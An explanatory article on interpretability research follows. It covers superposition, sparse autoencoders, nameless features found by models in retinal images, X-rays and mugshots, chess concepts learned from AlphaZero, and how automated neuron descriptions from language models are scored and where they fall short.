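# Using AI to analyse trained neural networks and find features people have no names for

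## Trained networks, features and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by a training procedure, rather than from rules somebody wrote. The procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs are mostly right. These networks label photographs, answer questions and read medical scans. During training, they learn to respond to patterns that nobody programmed. Some of these patterns have ordinary names, such as a curve or a dog's snout, while others match no human word. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to establish what the patterns are and how networks use them. Researchers increasingly use other AI systems to search for patterns, display them, describe them in words and test the descriptions.

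### Layers, weights and activations

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers, the colour values of the pixels, and outputs a score for each label it can assign, such as "cat" or "dog". It computes these scores through layers of units called neurons. A neuron's activation is the value it takes when the network processes a particular input. To calculate it, the network multiplies the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Training sets the weights, and each weight determines how strongly one neuron influences another.

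If a neuron receives input from two earlier neurons through weights of 0.5 and −0.3, and their activations are 2 and 1, the total is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, leaving out the constant. If the second activation rises to 4, the total falls to −0.2 and the neuron's activation is zero. A whole network repeats this calculation with millions of weights or more. In an image network, the same neuron usually operates at many positions in the picture and has an activation at each. In a language model, it has an activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

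Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight and compute every activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that doing so still doesn't enable anyone to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to a lack of compressibility. Three rules guarantee that a player never loses at tic-tac-toe, but no one knows a short list that does the same for Go, and a network that recognises everyday objects has absorbed many particulars about the world that may have no short description either. They leave open the possibility that someone will find a useful intermediate language.

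A weight gives the strength of the link between two neurons, so it is uninformative until we know what those neurons respond to.

### Features as neurons and as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. They found a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. The photographs that activated these neurons most strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Feature visualisation, which optimises an image to raise a neuron's activation, also produced curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation faded as that of the next neuron in the family rose. They also set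 the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one. They concede that none of this fully excludes some rare second stimulus that also activates the neurons.

A feature can also be spread across several neurons, and researchers then describe it as a direction, meaning a fixed proportion among the neurons' activations. For example, a layer might have only two neurons, A and B, whose activations can be negative. A picture of a dog produces A = 0.6 and B = 0.8, and a picture of a car produces A = 0.8 and B = −0.6. The amount of "dog" present is 0.6A + 0.8B, which is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the dog picture and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the car picture. Neuron A is more active for the car than for the dog, so A alone would be misleading, but the two neurons together separate the pictures without error. A picture with both a dog and a car gives the sum of the two patterns,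 A = 1.4 and B = 0.2. The dog formula still gives 1, and so does the matching formula for the car, 0.8A − 0.6B.

In general, if features 1, 2, … are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂, … and have directions *W*₁, *W*₂, …, the layer's activations are *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … . Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a representation linear and suspect that networks favour it because most of their computation consists of sums like these. Not everything is represented this way. *The world inside neural networks*, by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the days of the week and the months of the year form closed loops in the activations of language models, and that colours form curved surfaces in those of image models.

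### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neuron A in the example responds to dogs and to cars. Real networks have many neurons like this, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues took the three to be separate because feature visualisation produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a quality they all share. However, the newsletter post *I Can See Everything* reports that Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its classic evidence. Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

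One explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. A layer with *d* neurons has room for at most *d* directions at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*, so a layer with thousands of neurons could hold far more features than neurons if a little interference between features is acceptable.

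*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two dimensions. If the three directions are spaced evenly around a circle, they can be red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). An input that contains only red gives A = 1 and B = 0. The readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the input exactly. With red and green together, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. With all three, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely occur together.

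Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such an arrangement. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a smaller number of neurons and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two neurons, a network trained on features that were active most of the time kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning seldom active, the network stored the extra ones as overlapping directions. The network needed the ReLU at its output to do this; without it, a network with five neurons and 20 features stored only the five most important, however sparse the data.

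This demonstrates that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can have other causes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three. The dog-and-car example illustrates one of them. Its two features are at right angles and do not overlap, and both neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions do not line up with them. The strongest direct evidence from InceptionV1 was a neuron that detected almost only cars, whose car feature was spread in the next layer over neurons that mainly detected dogs. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

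### Sparse autoencoders

Examining neurons one at a time will not find features that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, sorts the methods for separating such features into four families. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

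The procedure begins with a record of the activations of one layer over a large body of text. Call the activations for a single token **x**. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns **x** into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **e**ᵢ is a learned set of weights for feature *i* and *b*ᵢ a learned constant. Because ReLU removes negative values, most entries in the list can be exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions **d**ᵢ of the active features, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant **b**:

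$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active or as active features become stronger. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening every **d**ᵢ, without making the list any sparser. Nothing in the formula refers to words or human concepts. Training favours features that help rebuild activations with a small penalty, and people have to investigate afterwards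 whether they can recognise them.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token. One feature in the largest autoencoder responds to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The autoencoders' reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

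Later designs produced sparsity in other ways. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set the number of active features directly. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features, few of them dead, on activations from GPT-4. An autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features for GPT-4o and allows 64 to be active at a time. These choices affect which features researchers find. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared autoencoders with 16,000 and 131,000 features for the same model, and the larger one seemed to contain more features specific to the text it was trained on.

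The method also works on image networks, including, more recently, medical ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied it to the early layers of that network. The method split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and revealed curve detectors at orientations missing from the family of neurons described earlier. People had missed these features even though they had examined the network neuron by neuron.

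### Where, what and how

A heatmap marks the parts of an input that mattered for a network's output. One common method starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which features there the network used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its heatmaps for three people all highlight the eyes, but the network relied on different features for each person. It put one in the 3–7 age group because of large irises and round eyes, another in the 25–32 group because more of the white of the eye was visible and the eyebrows were more apparent, and the third in the over-60 group because of wrinkles and tear sacs. Similarly, a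 heatmap that highlights one corner of a medical scan doesn't show a doctor which feature in that corner affected the output.

A feature describes what the network responded to. In another example from Achtibat and colleagues, a heatmap for a bird called the northern flicker highlighted the head. They then divided the score among individual neurons and looked at the images for which each neuron mattered most. The dotted texture of the plumage made the largest contribution.

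Knowing the feature still does not explain how the network computes it or what happens to it next. Explaining the mechanism in practice means following the weights from one feature to another. Olah and colleagues found a simple mechanism for the car neuron in InceptionV1, which combines window features at the top of its receptive field with wheel features at the bottom. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) shows how a description can be good even when the mechanism is unknown. The description "activates on full stops" would be accurate whether the neuron prepares a capital letter for the next word or is part of a sentence counter.

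### The number of parts

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in a network with about 10,000 of them. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) puts the number in today's frontier models in the millions. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 25 years to study the largest GPT-2. At the same rate, the features of the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, excluding dead ones, would take that person nearly a thousand years.

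Software can describe features much more cheaply than people can. Paulo and colleagues built a system in which a language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes a description of it. They estimated that it could describe a million features for 200 dollars. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 and found that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly in its tests. Among the reasons it suggested was that some neurons may represent a single concept that people have no word for.

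## What it means for a feature to have no name

OpenAI has suggested that some neurons represent a concept people have no word for, which could mean several things. People may see a pattern but never have needed a word for it. For example, most of us recognise a friend's walk from a distance but would struggle to describe it. Other patterns go unseen until somebody points them out, like the white arrow between the last two letters of the FedEx logo. A pattern may also be too faint for human vision. If a scanner makes every pixel of one group's images brighter by one part in a thousand, nobody will notice, but a program that averages a million pixels can easily detect the difference.

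Sometimes a model uses too many cues for any short description. Suppose photographs of the eye contain many independent details, each present in 55% of men and 45% of women. Someone who judges sex by a single detail is right 55% of the time. A majority vote over 100 details is right about 84% of the time, and over 400 details about 98%. Every detail might be visible and have its own name, but an accurate account of what the model uses would have to list them all. Lillicrap and Kording described this lack of compressibility.

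Finally, the feature may reflect a fault in the data rather than a pattern in the body. If a clinic photographs most of its male patients with one camera and most of its female patients with another, a model can predict sex by identifying the camera, without any biological link between the image pattern and sex. The camera is then a confounder, because it is correlated with both.

Experiments can tell these cases apart, at least in principle. If people do well at the task without help, they can see the pattern and only lack a word for it. If they start near chance but improve after getting feedback or being shown the difference in isolation, they needed it pointed out. If neither helps, the pattern may be too faint, in which case exaggerating it should help. Or there may be too many cues for anyone to combine, and researchers would then find many cues that each account for a little of the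 model's accuracy. Human performance can't show whether the pattern is a fault in the data, because such faults can be obvious or invisible to people. The usual check is to run the model on images from other hospitals, where the same fault is less likely.

### Sex, race and age in medical images

Three well-known results in medical imaging are often described as features without names. In each, the model's output has an ordinary name, but whatever the model uses in the image to produce that output has no name.

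In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to predict several facts about patients, including sex, from photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. For sex, the networks had an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was the same for 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and for 999 patients from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

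Poplin and colleagues had no established human baseline for this and did not measure one. An ophthalmologist normally knows the patient's sex, so has no reason to look for it in the photograph. The lack of a known visual sign of sex is therefore weak evidence that nobody could learn to see one.

The two tests also ruled out little. The EyePACS clinics used several makes of camera, so a quirk of one camera is an unlikely explanation. But the training data included other patients from both sources, so any difference in how those sources photographed men and women would have helped the model in both tests. Ophthalmologists who did not know what each model predicted examined heatmaps for 100 images. For sex, the heatmaps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but did not identify a feature there. Poplin and colleagues made the heatmaps with smaller networks that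 they trained separately, and these may not work in the same way as the one that scored 0.97.

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, tested many more explanations for an equally surprising result. Their networks predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.99, and of 0.89 to 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals that contributed no training data. They write that human experts cannot do this because radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in these images, but they did not ask radiologists to try.

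Banerjee and colleagues first gave models only a candidate explanation from which to predict race, and these models did poorly. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and breast density, in a separate test on mammograms, gave 0.54. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the image model still scored 0.93 or 0.94. Capping the brightness of the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, made little difference. The patients' age and sex also made little difference. In two of the three X-ray collections, patients of all races went through the same locations and procedures, which is evidence against differences in equipment as the explanation. Banerjee and colleagues concede that some combination of these factors might still explain the result.

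Other experiments tried to locate the information within the image. The researchers filtered the X-rays until only fine detail remained, and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks trained on these images still predicted race well. This is the strongest evidence in the three studies for a pattern too faint for human vision, although it may not apply to unfiltered X-rays. Networks trained on images without the fine detail also did well, until the blurring became obvious.

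The researchers then divided each X-ray into nine squares. Deleting any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that saw only one square from the top row scored 0.87 or 0.88, and one that saw only the middle square of the bottom row scored 0.60. These results fit equally well with a model that adds up many small cues from all over the chest and one that uses a single cue present nearly everywhere. That single cue could be something with an ordinary name, such as a slight difference in overall contrast. Researchers have since used altered images to find attributes that affect the predictions of both sex and race, and have tested some of them.

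The third result concerns age. A 2026 study from the University of Lausanne estimated age from the retinal images of 71,343 UK Biobank participants. According to Techno-Science, a science news site, the researchers split the participants into five groups and tested each group with a model trained on the other four. The estimates were wrong by 2.85 years on average, and by about 3.35 years in the Rotterdam Study, an independent population. The model of Poplin and colleagues was wrong by an average of 3.26 years on its UK Biobank patients, and guessing the average age for everyone would have been wrong by 7.06 years.

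Given the Rotterdam test, a peculiarity of the UK Biobank images is unlikely to explain the result. Neither Techno-Science nor Swissinfo's *Swiss AI tech helps determine biological age from retina images* (2026) mentions a comparison with doctors. The model relied on blood vessels, the centre of the retina and the area around the optic nerve, so it probably combines several cues.

The researchers were mainly interested in the model's errors. If the model estimates from a retinal image that a 60-year-old is 65, that person has a "retinal age gap" of five years. People with larger gaps were more likely to smoke and to have diabetes or high blood pressure, and more likely to have a stroke, develop dementia or die in later years. The errors therefore contain information about health, but they don't show whether the model has found a new visual sign. It may be detecting damage that doctors already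 recognise and have a name for, such as the damage high blood pressure can cause. The study doesn't show that an ageing retina causes any of these diseases.

### How people named what an algorithm used in mugshots

Unlike these three studies, *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024), which comes from a different field, tried to teach people to see what the model used. In the United States, judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict these decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from the defendant's mugshot alone. The network predicts the judge's decision, not whether the defendant is dangerous. Its AUC was 0.625. Judges' decisions are hard to predict, and even a model with all the available information reached only 0.780.

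People did much worse. Ludwig and Mullainathan showed them pairs of real mugshots, matched for sex, race and age, and paid them for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had jailed. They were right 51.4% of the time, even with feedback after every pair. Any two real faces differ in many ways, most of them unrelated to the judge's decision.

Ludwig and Mullainathan created pairs of synthetic faces that differed mainly in what affected the algorithm's prediction. If a program changes the pixels of a photograph directly to raise the predicted risk of jail, the result stops looking like a face. So they first trained an image generator on mugshots. One network in the generator produces synthetic faces, another learns to tell them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. They then altered a synthetic face in small steps to raise or lower the predicted risk, staying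 within the range of faces the generator can produce. In one example, two versions of the same man had predicted risks of 13% and 41%.

The procedure was tested on a feature with a known name, predicted age, before it was used on an unknown one. When pairs of faces differed in predicted age, people picked the older face 97.8% of the time without being told what to look for, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

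For the jail predictions, 54 people saw 50 altered pairs each. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what the difference was, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the defendant looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan then trained a new predictor on pairs of defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, used it to make new altered faces, and showed them to 52 other people. About 22% of the comments described a wide, round or full face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

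People could agree on a name for a feature and still be wrong about what the algorithm detects. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan had 343 other people rate 32,881 real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and collected ratings of heavy-facedness in a similar way. They then compared the ratings with the algorithm's predictions and with the judges' decisions. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall.

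| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the algorithm's predicted risk of jail, per standard deviation of the rating | 1.74 percentage points | 2.17 percentage points |
| Fall in the actual rate of jailing, per standard deviation of the rating | 2.0 percentage points | 2.8 percentage points |

Both names, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", passed the test. The features they describe correlate with judges' decisions, but this does not prove that a tidier defendant would have gone free. A laboratory experiment gives some support for a causal effect, though the participants playing the judge were ordinary people. They saw criminal records alongside faces that the researchers had altered at random, and they were more likely to jail defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced.

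Professionals did not seem to know about either feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges go by, and nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like heavy-facedness. The staff's guesses about which defendants judges had jailed were still about as accurate as the algorithm's. Together, the two sets of predictions explained slightly more of the variation in judges' decisions than the sum of what each explained alone, which suggests that the staff relied on different information. Some of that information may be as nameless as the algorithm's was.

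This is a clear example of a pattern that people see only after someone points it out. It also shows that the missing name can be an existing word, since everybody knew the word "well-groomed" but didn't know that it applied here.

The names are rough, however. Two people's ratings of the same face for grooming correlated at only 0.14, so the researchers had to average several ratings to get a usable measurement. All the features together, old and new, explain 27% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions. The rest might come from further features that people could name, many small cues, or prediction error. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest repeating the procedure to find more features, but do not say how many rounds would work.

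### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words to understand AI systems. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept they seem to share will differ on close inspection. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that followed the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues object that the familiar word encourages researchers to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the differences still need investigating.

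Another argument for describing networks in words is that people keep using a word only if it is neither too specific nor too general. On this view, a complete account of a network's weights is too specific, like a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table. A word as broad as "thing" is too general to be useful.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but they argue that a long description is too cumbersome to replace a missing word. Without the word "house", English speakers could describe a house every time they wanted to mention one, but they would have trouble forming words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap in vocabulary to widen, not close, as models improve, because a system that outperforms people must be doing something people do not yet know how to do.

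The reply about "house" is convincing for a concept that people already understand and merely find tedious to spell out, but less so when a prediction depends on hundreds of small cues. A new word would let people refer to all the cues together, but they would know no more about them than before. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to something doesn't mean understanding it.

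They also built a method for teaching a language model a new word. A language model stores each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method adds an entry *w* to the vocabulary, gives it an embedding *E*ᵥ that starts out random or as a copy of an existing word's, and puts the word into ordinary prompts. Each prompt *x* comes with a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋. Training looks for the embedding that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

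$$\min_{E_v}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_+, y_-)\big]$$

The loss 𝓛 is low when the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over all the examples. Training changes only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never met the length limits with "ensure", and met them much more often with the new word. Another new word stood for variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The variety word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

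Both of these words were used to convey a human concept to the model. Only the third experiment tried to capture one of the model's own concepts, which was what Gemma scores as a good response. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The model could therefore combine the new word with ordinary ones. But the researchers describe what they learned from it in existing English, saying that the good answers were effusive and used rich language, and that refusals often scored worst. The experiment shows that a new word can control a model, but it is much weaker evidence that people need new words to understand one.

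### Chess concepts without names

Another experiment used almost no words. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for concepts that human players do not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

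They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, as with the features described earlier. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game and prefers some to others. Schut and colleagues searched for a direction **v** that was more strongly present at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of an inferior one:

$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ \ge\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

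Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations at step *t* of the better and the worse continuation. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v** keeps most of them at zero, so the concept involves few neurons. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality was reversed.

Many directions satisfy such conditions without meaning anything, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI program got better at similar positions after seeing positions that illustrated it. It was new if it contained information found in the activations for AlphaZero's own games but not in those for human games.

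In one of the resulting positions, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece there. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the far side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's moves for positions that illustrated the concepts, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody gave them names for the concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the second set of puzzles than in the first. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points, based on 36 to 48 puzzles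 per player.

These numbers are small. If a player's 48 puzzles were split evenly over the three stages, a gain of 6 points would be one more correct answer out of 16. The study also compares each player only with their own earlier score, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from a better sense of what kind of move the researchers wanted. The players' comments suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn a machine's concept from examples alone, but the study tested only four exceptional players, so we don't know how well this would work for anyone else.

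### What a name adds

A name may add nothing for someone who already has the skill. A grandmaster, for example, may recognise a pattern and play the right move without having a name for it. Similarly, the professionals in the mugshot study predicted judges' decisions about as well as the algorithm did, without mentioning the features it used.

A name is mainly useful to other people. Once the researchers had proposed "well-groomed" as a hypothesis, 343 strangers who had never seen the altered faces could rate real faces for it, and their ratings could have shown that the name was wrong. The name also allowed the researchers to hold grooming constant and look for the next feature. It also lets a lawyer object that a judge is jailing people for being scruffy, which would be hard to do if the feature were known only as a direction in a network's activations.

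A feature's name doesn't have to be a dictionary word. "Pattern 12" would work just as well if it came with enough examples or instructions for a newcomer to find the same pattern in new images. A familiar word without them can be worse than a number, because people will assume they know what it means.

A name also matters less when there is another way to check the skill. Chess players can manage without one because a strong program can grade every move. A radiologist who has learned from examples to see a new pattern in X-rays may have to wait years to find out whether it predicts disease. Until then, colleagues can test the skill only if they agree on how to mark which images contain the pattern.

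## Models that describe another network's parts in words

In the mugshot study, people proposed names for what the algorithm detected, and other people tested the names. A language model can do both jobs, and it can repeat them for every neuron in a large network. Researchers use language models to describe units (single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder) by examining many inputs that activate them. Such a description should hold for any input. Researchers also use language models to translate one internal state, such as a chatbot's activations at one word of a conversation, into text that applies only to that moment.

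### Describe, predict and score

Much of the later work on units follows the procedure that OpenAI applied to GPT-2 in 2023. GPT-4 wrote a description of a neuron (the explainer role), then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone (the simulator role).

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 excerpts of text and recorded the neuron's activation at every token. They gave the explainer the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, and it wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. The simulator then received the description and some test excerpts, without the true activations, and predicted an activation for each token. The explanation score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

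$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. Suppose the explainer has described a neuron as responding to "cars", and the test text has five words:

| | the | car | in | truck | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
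| True activation | 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The averages are 3.6 and 2.6. The numerator is 67.2 and the two sums in the denominator are 81.2 and 75.2, so the score is 67.2 / √(81.2 × 75.2), or about 0.86. This is high by the standard of OpenAI, which takes 0.8 to mean that a description accounts for most of what activates the neuron strongly. But the neuron responds almost as much to trucks as to cars, and the description largely misses trucks. Even if the simulator had predicted 0 for "truck", the score would have been 0.67. If the test text hadn't contained "truck", the score on the other four words would have been 0.99.

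The choice of test text matters a great deal because most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron.

OpenAI found that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but considered most of those neurons not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers applied the procedure to larger networks. Larger explainers did better, as did an explainer that had to think of counterexamples and then revise its description. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than people's.

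OpenAI also searched for directions that are easy to describe. The search starts from a random direction, has the explainer describe it, adjusts the direction to fit the description better, and repeats. In one layer, the directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But because the search selects for directions that suit a short English description, it would tend to move away from a feature that has no name.

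Correlation also ignores what the rest of the network does with a neuron. To test this, OpenAI replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2's output changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated activations})}{D(\text{average activation})}$$

Here *D* is the average difference between GPT-2's usual probabilities for the next token and its probabilities after the replacement in brackets. If *D* is 0.01 with the predictions and 0.04 with the neuron's average value, the score is 0.75. Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute. OpenAI mostly used correlation instead, after finding it a reasonable substitute.

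### Faults in high-scoring descriptions

Explanation scores penalise overly broad descriptions too little. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI calculated its score from ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the description does well on them. Only a random excerpt containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

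Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing test sentences to fit the description. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases covered by the description and put them into sentences. To find what the description missed, they also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether the description covered them.

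On average, only 64% of the examples that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the tokens that activated the neuron fitted the description. For example, a neuron with the description "years, specifically four-digit years" responded to 1959 in one sentence but not to 2003 in another. The descriptions were still far better than chance, with a combined score of 0.56 on the two measures, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with neurons at random. But among these 300 neurons, those with higher explanation scores did not have more accurate descriptions (the correlation was −0.1).

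Some of the errors come from the vagueness of English. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, and the two readings imply different activations. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium. It would remove this ambiguity, but people would need training to read the descriptions, and somebody would still have to define each property precisely enough to program it.

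Even an accurate description does not show that the network uses the property described. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If one of its neurons represents the year, replacing that neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such experiments on groups of neurons with similar descriptions, using tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

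Neurons chosen for their descriptions had no more effect on the answer than neurons chosen at random, except on tasks involving numbers, where their effect was somewhat larger. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a far larger effect on every task. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

The last result may be due to the neurons rather than the descriptions. If a network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one of them would not let anybody control the concept. The comparison with simple correlation is stronger evidence against the descriptions, because choosing neurons by description gave worse results than choosing from the same neurons by correlation.

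### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

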